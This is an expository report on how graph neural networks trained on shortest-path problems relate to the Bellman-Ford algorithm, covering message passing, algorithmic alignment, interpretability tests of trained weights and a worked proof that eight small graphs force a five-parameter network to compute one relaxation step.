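# Reverse-engineering graph networks trained on shortest paths

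## Shortest paths, the Bellman-Ford algorithm and message-passing networks

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as cities joined by roads or atoms joined by bonds. Researchers often train these networks on problems that already have a textbook algorithm. A common choice is the shortest-path problem, where the network receives the length of every edge and has to output each node's distance from a starting point. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, is the classical method that works most like a graph network. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that under certain training conditions a network has to carry out that algorithm's update rule. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, then identified the few connections in a trained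 network that do the calculation. To follow either paper, a reader needs to know the algorithm, the type of network and an older idea about why the two fit together.

### Distances and relaxation

Each edge in a weighted graph has a number called its weight. The length of a path is the sum of the weights of its edges. The task is to find the length of the shortest path from one node, the source s, to every other node. The textbook chapter *Shortest Paths* uses the example of a drive between two cities in the American Midwest, with driving times as weights.

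The chapter uses directed edges because roads can be slower in one direction than in the other. Nerem and colleagues use undirected edges and allow no negative weights. Excluding negative weights matters because the edges are undirected. If a method treats an undirected edge as two one-way edges, a path could cross an edge of weight −1 back and forth forever, and its total weight would fall each time.

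Nearly all methods keep an estimate for each node, the length of the best path found so far. At the start, the source has 0 and every other node has infinity. Suppose node u has the estimate 1, and an edge of weight 2 leads from u to v, whose estimate is 4. The route through u has length 3, so v's estimate is too high. *Shortest Paths* calls such an edge "tense", and calls lowering v's estimate to 3 "relaxing" the edge. If the graph has no cycle of negative total weight, relaxing tense edges in any order until none remain gives the correct distances.

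Relaxing a whole node is more convenient than relaxing a single edge. Relaxing a node replaces its estimate with the smallest value, over all its neighbours, of the neighbour's estimate plus the weight of the connecting edge.

### The Bellman-Ford step

The Bellman-Ford algorithm leaves no order to choose. It relaxes every node simultaneously, then does so again. Write x(v) for the estimate at node v, w(u, v) for the weight of the edge between u and v, and N(v) for the neighbours of v. By convention N(v) includes v itself, through a self-loop (an edge from v to v) of weight zero. One Bellman-Ford step, written Γ, gives every node the new estimate

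x′(v) = min over u in N(v) of [ x(u) + w(u, v) ].

Γ updates the estimates on a graph without changing the graph, so its output can serve as its next input. Γ^K denotes K steps in a row.

A graph with four nodes can show how the Bellman-Ford algorithm works. The source s has an edge of weight 4 to a and an edge of weight 1 to b. An edge of weight 2 joins b and a, and an edge of weight 1 joins a and c. A computer needs a finite number in place of infinity, and this example uses 1000.

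| | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1000 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In step 1 only the neighbours of the source get a useful value, the weight of their direct edge. In step 2 node a has four candidates: its current value of 4, the direct edge from s (0 + 4), the path through b (1 + 2) and the path through c (1000 + 1). The smallest is 3. Node c gets 5 in the same step, because its update uses a's value from before the step, which was 4. If the algorithm relaxed the nodes one after another, a first and then c, c would reach its final value of 4 one step sooner. In step 3 the lower value at a reduces c to 4, and a fourth step changes nothing.

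After step 2, c holds 5, the length of the shortest path to it from the source with at most two edges, s–a–c. Its true distance from the source is 4, along s–b–a–c, which has three edges. The K-step distance to a node is the length of the shortest path to it from the source with at most K edges, and Γ^K computes this from the starting values. This follows by induction. A path to v with at most K edges reaches v over a last edge from some neighbour u, and the rest of the path reaches u with at most K − 1 edges. So if the previous step got all the (K − 1)-step distances right, taking one more minimum over the neighbours gives the correct K-step distances. Solving a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems of the same kind is called dynamic programming.

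This distinction matters when judging a trained network. A two-layer network whose target is Γ² should output 5 for node c, and an output of 4 would count as an error. In a graph with n nodes, n − 1 steps are always enough to find the true distances, because a shortest path doesn't need to visit any node twice, and a graph of 200 nodes may need all 199 steps.

Kociumaka and Polak (2022), in *Bellman–Ford is optimal for shortest hop-bounded paths*, studied K-step distance as a problem in its own right. Ordinary shortest paths can be found much faster than with Bellman-Ford, even when weights are negative. When paths are limited to h edges, Bellman-Ford takes time proportional to h times the number of edges. Kociumaka and Polak showed that no algorithm can do substantially better, even on undirected graphs without negative weights, if a standard conjecture holds (that finding the distances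 between all pairs of nodes takes roughly cubic time). Their result limits running time but does not determine how a neural network computes its answers.

### Self-loops and the unreached value

Two conventions in the step matter more than they appear to. The first is the self-loop, which lets a node keep its current estimate. Without self-loops, node b in the example still gets the correct estimate of 1 after step 1, from its edge to the source. But the source no longer has 0, because it had to take the smallest value available through its neighbours, 1000 + 1. In step 2, b can be updated only from s and a. The smallest value available is a's 4 plus 2, so b's estimate changes from the correct 1 to an incorrect 6.

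Without self-loops, the step computes the shortest walk with *exactly* K edges. The only two-edge walk from s to b is s–a–b, which has length 6. Kociumaka and Polak note that adding a zero-length loop only at the source is enough to turn "exactly K" into "at most K", since a walk can use up its spare edges on that loop before leaving the source.

The other convention is the unreached value, β, the finite number that replaces infinity. Nerem and colleagues require β to be greater than the sum of all edge weights in the graph. A path that visits no node twice uses each edge at most once, so its length is always less than β and will replace it. The weights in the example add up to 8, so 9 would have worked as well as 1000. If β were 3, node c would start at 3 and stay there, although its true distance is 4, because no path to it is shorter than 3. He and colleagues use 1000, which is larger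 than any path length in their data. Since the choice is arbitrary, Nerem and colleagues leave unreached nodes out of the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

### Message-passing layers

The networks in this report are message-passing networks. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave a single description of this family that covered at least eight earlier models. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features. A layer updates a node's features by computing a message from each neighbour, combining these messages into one, and computing new features from the combined message and the old features.

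Two small neural networks in each layer do the part that training can adjust. The aggregation function, f_agg, computes a message from a neighbour's features and the weight of the connecting edge. (The name is slightly unfortunate, as it prepares the messages and does not combine them.) The update function, f_up, computes the node's new features. With h(v) for the features of node v, a layer is

h′(v) = f_up( COMBINE over u in N(v) of f_agg( h(u), w(u, v) ), h(v) ).

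Both functions are ordinary feedforward networks. They multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add a vector of constants (the biases) and apply a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They may then repeat these steps with another matrix. Without the ReLU, any sequence of these steps would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Nerem and colleagues also apply a ReLU after the last matrix, so no feature or message is ever negative. The network can still represent distances on graphs with non-negative weights, because those distances are never negative either.

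All nodes within a layer share the same f_agg and f_up, so the number of weights does not depend on the size of the graph. A network trained on graphs of six nodes will run unchanged on a graph of 200, though its output may not be correct. The number of layers limits how far information can travel. Each layer moves it by one edge, so after two layers a node's features can depend only on what lies within two edges of it. In the example, a single layer cannot give c any information about s.

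COMBINE can be a sum, a mean, a maximum or a minimum. It must not depend on the order of the neighbours, because a graph has no such order. At node a in step 2, for example, the messages are 4, 4, 3 and 1001 if f_agg has learned to add. Their sum is 1012, their mean 253 and their maximum 1001, but the algorithm uses their minimum, 3. A network that sums would have to encode its messages so that f_up could recover the smallest one from the total, for any number of neighbours. Nerem and colleagues chose the minimum, and He and colleagues followed them. A graph network that combines messages this way is called a min-aggregation network (MinAgg GNN in the papers). When messages have several coordinates, it takes the minimum of each one separately, so the first coordinate of the result may come from one neighbour and the second from another.

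### The layer beside the step

With the minimum in place, the layer and the Bellman-Ford step line up almost symbol for symbol.

| Bellman-Ford step | Min-aggregation layer | What supplies the match |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate x(u) | Features h(u) | Training: some coordinate has to carry the estimate |
| Weight w(u, v) | The same number | The input |
| Sum x(u) + w(u, v) | Message f_agg( h(u), w(u, v) ) | Training |
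| Minimum over N(v) | Minimum over N(v), in each coordinate | The architecture |
| Own estimate, x(v) + 0 | Own message, f_agg( h(v), 0 ) | The self-loop, then training |
| The minimum is the new estimate | f_up( minimum, h(v) ) | Training: f_up has to pass the minimum on |

Very little remains to be learned, since the aggregation function only has to add two numbers, the update function only has to leave one unchanged, and both operations are linear. Nerem and colleagues give weights that do this exactly, with all biases set to zero. The first matrix of f_agg has two entries equal to 1 in the same row, one for the estimate and one for the edge weight, and every later matrix has a single 1 that passes the result on. Node b's message to node a in step 2 is then ReLU(1·1 + 1·2) = 3, the correct value. No value in the calculation is negative, so the ReLU never changes anything, and the layer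 computes the same result as Γ on every graph whose weights sum to less than β.

The node's old features, h(v), also go directly into f_up, which gives the node a second way to keep its estimate. The hand-made solution ignores this input in the layers that compute a step, because the self-loop already does this. It uses the input only when a network has more layers than steps to compute, and the extra layers then copy h(v).

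### Algorithmic alignment

The claim that suitable weights exist is a weak one, because large feedforward networks can represent nearly anything, and for any graph network there is a plain feedforward network that can represent all the same functions. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) argued from this fact that if both kinds of network can express the solution but one does much better on test examples, the difference must lie in what each can easily learn. The paper explained the difference by algorithmic alignment, a match between the structure of a network and the steps of an algorithm, so that each part has only a simple function to learn. Its main example was shortest paths. A graph network's architecture already contains the loops over steps and nodes, so the network has to learn only the relaxation inside them, whereas a single feedforward network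 would have to learn the loops as well.

The formal definition measures simplicity by the number of training examples. Let C(f) be the smallest number of examples from which a part of the network learns the function f to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ on a fresh input. Suppose that a network has n parts, and that it would compute the target exactly if the functions f₁, …, fₙ took the place of those parts. The network then aligns with the target, at level M, if

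n · max C(fᵢ) ≤ M.

A small M means good alignment. Xu and colleagues proved that M examples are enough to learn the whole target, up to constant factors in ε and δ, but they needed strong simplifying assumptions. The main one is that the parts train one after another, each with the correct intermediate results as labels. As they point out, nobody has such labels in practice. Their experiments trained the whole network at once and showed the pattern they expected: on dynamic-programming tasks only graph networks with enough layers did well on test examples, although every model had fitted its training set perfectly. (Those networks combined messages by a sum, so they had less of the algorithm in their design than a min-aggregation network has.)

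In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) asked whether anyone had truly demonstrated the alignment between graph networks and dynamic programming. They used category theory and abstract algebra to connect the two in general, beyond single cases such as Bellman-Ford. By 2024, when *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* appeared, rewriting Bellman-Ford relaxation as message passing was a standard example.

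Alignment in this sense concerns how easily a network learns and does not describe what a particular network has learned. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues also covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, so it does not apply to graphs much larger than those used in training.

The four-node graph shows how a network whose architecture is perfectly aligned with Bellman-Ford can make no errors in training and still not learn the algorithm. If a network trains only on graphs in their starting state, with one Bellman-Ford step as the target, every correct answer for a node next to the source is the weight of a single edge. The network could get all of these right with the rule "if a neighbour has the value 0, output the weight of the edge to it", without ever adding anything. Given the state after step 1, it would output 4 for node a, where the algorithm gives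 3, and it would have no answer for c.

Ruling out such a possibility requires either a proof about every network that passes the training test or an inspection of the trained weights. Mechanistic interpretability takes the second approach. It tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the parts of its internal computation that produce it, such as a small subset of neurons and connections (a circuit). Researchers test a proposed explanation by altering or removing those parts and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Much of this work concerns language models, for which usually nobody can write down in advance the algorithm the network should contain. For shortest paths, the candidate algorithm, Bellman-Ford, can be written in one line, and researchers can compare the trained weights with it.

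## What it means for a network to implement Bellman-Ford

Saying that a network trained on Bellman-Ford implements the algorithm can mean several things. The network might only give the same answers as the algorithm. It might also represent the algorithm's intermediate distances between its layers. Its weights might encode the update rule, and changing them might have exactly the effects the rule predicts. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before and needs its own evidence.

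### From matching outputs to successful interventions

With only some test graphs and the correct answers, a researcher can check whether a network's outputs match Bellman-Ford's, but the result covers only graphs like the ones tested. Nerem and colleagues trained two one-layer networks of the same design on a single Bellman-Ford step, one with a penalty on non-zero weights and one without. Both had a training error of 0.002. On test graphs of other shapes and sizes, the error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

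A perfect score on every test graph would not show how the network computes its answers. With enough features per node, a graph network could use its early layers to collect a map of the surrounding edges, then do the whole calculation in its last update function. Its outputs would be correct, but none of its features after the first layer would be a distance.

To support the claim that a network's layers match the steps of Bellman-Ford, a researcher has to look inside the network, on many graphs, for a feature that equals the one-step distance after layer 1, the two-step distance after layer 2, and so on. In the four-node example (edges s–a of weight 4, s–b of weight 1, a–b of weight 2 and a–c of weight 1), the feature at node a should be 4 after layer 1 and 3 after layer 2.

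A network can pass this test without containing the update rule. Suppose its aggregation function computes x + w and then subtracts ReLU(x + w − 10), which caps the message at 10. All distances in the four-node graph are below 10, so after every layer the network has the right value at every node reached from the source so far. For a node at distance 12 in another graph, it outputs 10.

Anyone who inspected the weights would see the extra neuron that imposes this cap. This report calls a network's weights readable only if they show the update rule and nothing else of consequence, meaning that one path of non-zero weights adds the estimate to the edge weight and carries the minimum to the output. Judging what is of consequence is difficult because training often leaves many small non-zero weights, and a researcher who ignores them is guessing that they do nothing. A researcher who accounted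 for every weight exactly could instead calculate the effect of any change to them.

That guess can be wrong. Suppose one neuron contributes 0.4(x + w) to the message and sixty others contribute 0.01(x + w) each. The contributions add up to exactly x + w, the correct message. Judging by the weights, the first neuron seems to compute the message and the others seem to be noise. If that were true, deleting the first neuron would reduce the messages to about zero. But they fall only to 60% of their correct value, because the other sixty neurons supply that much of the sum.

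Changing the weights can expose such a mistake by testing a specific prediction. In the hand-made two-layer network for the four-node graph, every non-zero weight is 1. If we double the weight that multiplies the edge length in layer 2, and the interpretation is right, the route to a through b now has length 1 + 2·2 = 5, so a should keep its old estimate of 4. The outputs for s, a, b and c should change from 0, 3, 1 and 5 to 0, 4, 1 and 6. A network that computed the original outputs in some other way would be unlikely to produce these numbers. He and colleagues use a cruder intervention, deleting weights, to check whether a proposed circuit works alone and whether the network fails without it.

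### Differences that do not matter

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same thing in the same way, so a comparison with Bellman-Ford has to ignore some differences between networks.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges the weight matrices but doesn't change the network's output. The coordinates of a message can also be swapped, because the network takes the minimum of each coordinate separately. A hidden layer with 64 neurons, the width that Nerem and colleagues use, has about 10^89 equivalent orderings. An interpretation of the network therefore can't depend on which neuron does the addition.

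Mixing coordinates before taking the minimum, however, can change the result. Take two messages, (4, 1) and (1, 4). Their coordinatewise minimum is (1, 1), whose coordinates add up to 2. If the network had added the coordinates first, both messages would have been 5, and so would the minimum. The next layer could not recover the 2 from this 5. The minimum therefore gives individual coordinates a significance that they would not have in a purely linear network.

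Scale is also free, within limits. A layer can store every distance multiplied by a positive constant a, as long as the next layer divides by a. With a = 0.5, layer 1 of a two-layer network computes the message 0.5·x(u) + 0.5·w(u, v), and layer 2 computes 2·h(u) + w(u, v). On the four-node graph this gives:

| | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Features after layer 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 500 |
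| One-step distances, for comparison | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1000 |
| Output of layer 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

At node a, layer 2 compares 2·2 + 0 = 4 (its own value), 0 + 4 = 4 (from s), 2·0.5 + 2 = 3 (from b) and 2·500 + 1 = 1001 (from c). These are the same four candidates as in the original algorithm. When Nerem and colleagues trained a two-layer network on two steps with a sparsity penalty, its weights approached this pattern. The first layer multiplied the estimate and the edge weight by the same number, and the second layer multiplied the estimate by the reciprocal of that number and the edge weight by 1.

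A test of the features should therefore allow one scaling constant per layer, but it must be the same for every node and graph. If node a needed a factor of 0.5 and node b a factor of 0.7, the next layer could not correct both with a single division.

The constant must also be positive, because a negative factor reverses the order of the candidates, and the minimum then selects the largest one. Multiplying node a's candidates of 4, 4, 3 and 1001 by 0.5 gives 2, 2, 1.5 and 500.5. The smallest is 1.5, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the correct 3. Multiplying the same candidates by −0.5 gives −2, −2, −1.5 and −500.5. The smallest is now −500.5, which corresponds to 1001. In the networks of Nerem and colleagues, the ReLU would turn all four negative messages into zero before the comparison, so the minimum could not distinguish the candidates at all.

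Finally, layers and steps need not correspond one to one. Nerem and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single step. With the penalty, the first layer learned to compute the step with its result multiplied by a, and the second layer copied that result and divided it by a.

### Training on the algorithm's own steps

Earlier researchers obtained layer-by-layer matches by training for them. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković and colleagues trained graph networks on the individual steps of algorithms. For Bellman-Ford, the network received each node's t-step distance and had to produce the (t + 1)-step distance. It also had to predict each node's predecessor (the node just before it on the best path found so far) and when to stop.

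Later work calls these intermediate values hints. For a graph with n nodes, *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* defines the hints of Bellman-Ford as the n − 1 successive lists of distances that the algorithm produces. Hints give the network feedback on every step, not just the final answer. CLRS-30, a standard benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms, supplies hints for each one.

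Suppose that someone inspects a network trained in this way and finds the two-step distances in its features after the second step. The training loss charged for every deviation from those distances, so the finding shows that training worked and not much more. The two-layer network of Nerem and colleagues is different, because its loss compares only the final output with the two-step distances. Nothing in the loss refers to the features after layer 1. If scaled one-step distances turn up there anyway, that is a real discovery. (The same can't be said of their one-layer networks. There the training target is itself a single step, and only the weights can reveal anything more.)

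Hints also don't determine how the network computes each list of distances from the previous one. For example, the network that caps its messages at 10 would match every hint on a training set with only short distances.

### Latent trajectories

In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) examined the features of a network trained with hints. They removed every ReLU from an existing graph network, leaving a maximum over neighbours as the only non-linear operation in its message-passing layer. Such a layer can still compute a Bellman-Ford step if it negates the messages before the maximum and the result after it. For node a in step 2, this gives −max(−4, −4, −3, −1001) = 3.

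Each node had 128 features. Mirjanić and colleagues recorded them after every step, took the maximum of each feature over all nodes to get one list of 128 numbers per graph and step, and looked for the directions in which these lists varied most. Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variance, compared with the 2.3% expected if the variance had been spread evenly.

They then changed the edge weights in ways that leave the algorithm's choices the same. One method gives each node v an arbitrary number h(v) and adds h(u) − h(v) to the weight of every edge from u to v. Along any path from s to v, the additions cancel except at the two ends, so the length of every such path changes by h(s) − h(v) and the shortest one stays the shortest. They made many variants of each of eight random graphs, and the variants of each graph formed a separate cluster in the feature space. The features thus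 reflect how the algorithm runs on a graph. This is largely expected after training with hints, since all the variants of a graph have the same predecessors as targets at every step.

The study also included interventions on the features, but not on the weights. Adding noise along the main direction of the nearest cluster reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 88.6%, while noise along a random direction reduced it only to 93.2%. Removing the main directions reduced it to 63.5%. These directions therefore matter to the output, but the experiments do not show which weights use them or what operation those weights perform.

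The network's errors are better evidence about what it computes. Mirjanić and colleagues compared its predictions with those of the true algorithm and three faulty versions: one that compared only edge weights, not the rest of the path, one that shrank distances by a constant, and one that added noise. The network's predictions were closest to the true algorithm's. But nearly all of its wrong final answers had been right at an earlier step, whereas Bellman-Ford never changes a correct answer. Running the network for more steps than a graph needed also made it less accurate, while extra steps don't affect Bellman-Ford's results.

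The network was also less accurate on long distances. Accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on test graphs with half as many edges as usual, where paths are longer, and recovered when the researchers scaled the edge weights down. Every prediction was wrong when the predicted distance was above 1.5. The Bellman-Ford step works at any scale, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the distances by the same number. A network whose accuracy depends on the scale therefore can't contain the exact step, whatever its trajectories look like.

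Many errors occurred where two paths had similar lengths. Mirjanić and colleagues suspected that the hard maximum caused these errors, because it passes a training signal back only through the winning message. When they replaced it with a softened version in a standard message-passing network, Bellman-Ford accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.4%, but this gain was about as large as the variation between runs, so the test was not decisive.

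### A compiled network as the standard of comparison

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, asked whether a trained network with fairly high accuracy had learned the mechanism of Bellman-Ford. They distinguished effectiveness, which is how often a network is right, from faithfulness, which is how closely its internal mechanism resembles the algorithm's. To measure faithfulness, they built a reference network by neural compilation, which calculates the weights from a program instead of training them.

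The architecture was GATv2, a type of graph attention network that combines messages by a weighted average. The network computes a score for each neighbour, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that neighbour, so averaging is almost the same as selecting its message. For instance, if each neighbour's score were −100 times its candidate distance, node a in step 2 would select b almost exactly.

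A program for the compiler specifies what the features stand for, how they change and which neighbour to select. For Bellman-Ford, each node's four features are its distance, whether the source has reached it, its predecessor and its identity. At each step, a node selects the neighbour with the smallest distance plus edge weight from those the source has already reached. If the source has reached none of them, the node keeps its current state. Large negative weights in the attention part turn short distances into high scores. Other weights copy and update the four features, and a decoder converts the stored predecessor into the name of a node. Saldyt and Kambhampati set the Bellman-Ford weights by hand before designing the programming language. The result has about 500 parameters, and they extended the same pattern to a network of the size used on the benchmark.

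Compilation revealed that a standard GATv2 layer has no natural place to add an edge weight to a distance. The layer uses edge weights to calculate attention scores, but the messages it averages do not include them. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore also tested a modified version with an extra path for edge weights.

The networks were trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested on larger ones. The benchmark's output for Bellman-Ford is each node's predecessor, so accuracy is the share of nodes whose predecessor the network predicts correctly.

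| Network trained on Bellman-Ford | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GATv2 | 86.59% ± 5.97 | 92.24% |
| Without hints | 90.14% ± 1.15 | 91.80% |
| With edge weights in the features | 90.67% ± 1.40 | 92.72% |
| Four features per node, standard | 38.97% ± 8.35 | 59.13% |
| Four features per node, modified | 74.38% ± 10.29 | 88.77% |

The compiled network is correct by construction, so the trained network's score of 87% shows that it does not carry out the algorithm exactly. It might still use roughly the same mechanism and make occasional mistakes. Saldyt and Kambhampati tested this by measuring how accurately the network predicts the algorithm's intermediate values at each step, and how well its attention weights match those of the correct mechanism, in which each node attends to the neighbour on the shortest path found so far. Comparing attention weights makes sense because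 they do not depend on the order or scale of the features.

The trained network failed by both measures. It predicted the intermediate values well only in the early steps, and its attention slightly resembled the correct pattern at first but then diverged. Because the training loss included these values as hints, the mismatch is strong evidence that the network is doing something else, whereas a match would have been only weak evidence of discovery. Leaving the hints out did not appear to harm accuracy. The table shows a small gain without them, but this may mean nothing because the 86.59% combines runs with slightly different settings.

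What the network does instead is less clear. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that information about edge weights may leak through the attention scores, or that the network adds up distances only in the decoder, which does a surprising amount of the computation. Their measures would count either method as unfaithful, even if it were a form of dynamic programming. The evidence is against one mechanism, in which attention selects the shortest candidate at each step, and does not rule out every related one.

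High accuracy did not guarantee faithfulness on an easier algorithm either. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from the source, one edge at a time. Networks trained on it without hints averaged 98.74% accuracy, and the best reached 100%. Networks trained with hints soon mispredicted the intermediate values, and their attention did not follow the algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge that such a network may track the right information in a form that its decoder can't recover. They found no strong relationship between effectiveness and faithfulness across their runs.

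Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before backing up, averaged only 11.82%. Simplifying depth-first search's hints did not help, and breadth-first search still reached 92.90% when its hints were stretched into a long sequence. Saldyt and Kambhampati take these results as support for their main hypothesis, that gradient descent learns algorithms best when many of their operations can run in parallel. Bellman-Ford is such an algorithm, so if they are right, it should be among the easier ones to learn.

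The smallest networks, with four features per node, can implement Bellman-Ford exactly, but with this architecture and training method, gradient descent did not find the exact weights from any of 1,024 random starting points. It also often failed to keep them when it started from them. In the two sets of runs that continued training from a compiled solution, average accuracy fell to 81% and 82%, with large differences that depended on the order of the training examples.

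## A five-parameter network that eight small graphs force to compute one step

The smallest networks that Saldyt and Kambhampati trained could hold exact Bellman-Ford weights, but training never found them. Nerem and colleagues begin with an even smaller network, which has five parameters. They used little more than the equation of a straight line to prove that if this network gives the right answers on eight tiny graphs, it computes one Bellman-Ford step on every graph.

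### The network and its training graphs

The network has a single layer and one number per node. The aggregation function and the update function are one neuron each:

message from u to v: m(u, v) = ReLU( W11·x(u) + W12·w(u, v) + b1 )

output at v: h(v) = ReLU( w2 · min over u in N(v) of m(u, v) + b2 ).

W11 multiplies the neighbour's estimate, W12 multiplies the edge weight, w2 multiplies the smallest message, and b1 and b2 are biases. The update function does not receive the node's old estimate, so a node can keep that estimate only through its self-loop. With W11 = W12 = w2 = 1 and b1 = b2 = 0, the network computes Γ.

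All eight training graphs are paths with the source at one end.

| Graphs | Weight a | Input values | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with one edge, of weight a | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, β | 0, a |
| Four with two edges, of weights a and 0 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 0, a, β | 0, a, a |

The one-edge graphs are in their starting state, and the two-edge graphs are in the state after one step. All of them use the same unreached value β, which must be above 16 because it has to exceed the total weight of every graph.

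Each kind of graph isolates one parameter. In a one-edge graph, the source has the value 0, so its message to the other node depends on W12 but not on W11. In a two-edge graph, the last edge has weight 0, so the message along it depends on W11 instead.

The one-edge graphs alone would barely constrain W11. With W11 = 0.5, W12 = w2 = 1, zero biases and β = 1000, the network gets all four right. But it would fail on the four-node graph from earlier (s–a of weight 4, s–b of weight 1, a–b of weight 2, a–c of weight 1). From the state after step 1, it would halve node a's own estimate and output 2, where the algorithm gives 3.

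### Two points fix a line

Suppose the network's output is exactly right at every node of the eight graphs. Take the far node of a one-edge graph. It receives two messages, one from itself and one from the source, and its output must be a:

a = ReLU( w2 · min{ ReLU(W11·β + b1), ReLU(W12·a + b1) } + b2 ).

The node's message to itself is computed from the unreached value and does not depend on a. If it were the smaller message in two of the four graphs, the network would give the same output for both, but the correct outputs differ. So this message can be the smaller one in at most one of the four graphs.

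That leaves at least three graphs where the source's message determines the output. If W12·a + b1 is zero or negative, the ReLU sets this message to 0 and the output is ReLU(b2), which again does not depend on a. This too can happen in at most one graph.

In the two or more graphs that remain, the inner ReLU changes nothing. The outer one changes nothing either, because the output is positive. The equation becomes

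a = w2·W12·a + (w2·b1 + b2)

for two different values of a. The right-hand side is a straight line in a, and only the line with slope 1 and intercept 0 equals a at two points. Therefore w2·W12 = 1 and w2·b1 + b2 = 0.

In a two-edge graph, the last node's message to itself is again ReLU(W11·β + b1), and the message it receives from the middle node is ReLU(W11·a + b1). The same elimination leaves two graphs and a line with slope w2·W11, so w2·W11 = 1.

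The elimination explains why there are four graphs of each kind when two points are enough for a line. With only the one-edge graphs of weights 2 and 4, the network could use the unreached value to get one of them right. With W12 = 1.5, w2 = 1, b1 = 0, b2 = −1 and W11 = 5/β, the unreached node sends itself the message 5, and the source sends it 1.5·a. The output is 3 − 1 = 2 for a = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4 for a = 4, and the source's output is 0, so every output is correct even though the slope is 1.5. On the graph of weight 6, the output is still 4 instead of 6.

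### The signs of w2 and b1

Some parameter settings satisfy these three equations but do not compute the step. The signs of w2 and b1 distinguish these settings from the ones that do.

w2 is positive. If it were negative, W11 and W12 would both equal 1/w2 and be negative too, so a larger distance would produce a smaller message. Since β is larger than any training weight, the unreached node's message to itself would be the smallest (or tie at zero) in all four one-edge graphs, and the four graphs would have identical outputs.

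b1 must be zero or positive for the source to get its correct output, 0. With positive weights, the smallest message the source receives is its own, ReLU(b1). If b1 were negative, this message would be 0 and the output would be b2. But b2 = −w2·b1 would then be positive, so the source would get a positive distance from itself.

On any graph with non-negative weights and estimates, every message is (x(u) + w(u, v))/w2 + b1, which is never negative, so the inner ReLU changes nothing. Multiplying by the positive number w2 does not change which message is smallest, and w2·b1 cancels b2. The output is therefore the minimum of x(u) + w(u, v) over N(v), which is Γ. In these solutions, w2 can be any positive number and b1 any non-negative number, and these two choices determine the other three parameters.

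The parameters w2 = 2, W11 = W12 = 0.5, b1 = 3 and b2 = −6 look very different from the hand-made solution. On the four-node graph after step 1, node a's messages are 5 from itself, 5 from s, 4.5 from b and 503.5 from c. The smallest is 4.5, which gives the correct value, 2·4.5 − 6 = 3. The last row of the table keeps the same w2, W11 and W12 but uses b1 = −1 and b2 = 2, which also satisfy the three equations.

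| | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, after step 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1000 |
| Smallest message, with b1 = 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Output, with b1 = 3 and b2 = −6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Output, with b1 = −1 and b2 = 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

With the negative bias, the network outputs 2 wherever the correct answer is below 2. No edge in the training set has a positive weight below 2, so on the training graphs the network is wrong only at the source.

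This argument corrects the version that Nerem and colleagues posted in March 2025, a year before they published the paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. For zero biases, the 2025 main text gives the condition W11 = W12 = w2, which would multiply every distance by the square of w2. The correct condition is W11 = W12 = 1/w2. The main text also presents the three equations (with W11 printed twice in place of W12) as sufficient, omitting the conditions on the signs. The appendix covers the signs, but it rules out a negative b1 with a one-edge graph of weight 0, which is not among the eight. The source node's label is enough to rule out a negative b1, so the theorem still holds.

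### Small errors in training

A trained network never fits its data exactly, so the exact result would be of little use alone. Theorem 2.2 of Nerem and colleagues therefore allows for error. Let ε be between 0 and 1, and suppose the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of the eight graphs. Then on any graph whose non-negative weights add up to less than β, the output at each node satisfies

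(1 − ε)·d − ε ≤ h(v) ≤ (1 + ε)·d + ε,

where d is the correct value after one step.

The proof follows the same route, with δ = ε/20. Two training graphs could have the same output only if their labels were less than 2δ < 0.1 apart, but the weights are at least 2 apart. The elimination therefore still leaves two one-edge graphs, and at each of them the line differs from a by less than δ. Together, these errors change the line's rise by less than 2δ over a distance of at least 2, so its slope is within δ of 1. The smaller of the two weights is at most 6, so the intercept is within 7δ of zero. Nerem and colleagues use a looser bound of 20δ, which is why the theorem contains a 20.

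The sign of w2 follows as before, since β is more than twice the largest one-edge weight and W11 and W12 are nearly equal. The bias b1 can now be slightly negative, a case the 2025 proof doesn't cover. The source's output would then be b2 (or 0, if b2 is negative), so b2 must be below δ. Cutting off negative messages can raise an output to b2 at most, so the bound still holds.

With these tighter constants, the error at a node is below δ·(d + 7). For a training error below 0.005 (so ε = 0.1) and a correct value of 100, the theorem's bound on the error is 10.1 and the tighter bound is 0.535.

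The bound doesn't depend on the number of nodes, the shape of the graph, or how the test graphs were chosen. Nerem and colleagues picked the eight training graphs because they pin down the parameters, whereas the training examples in the guarantee of Xu and colleagues are sampled from a distribution.

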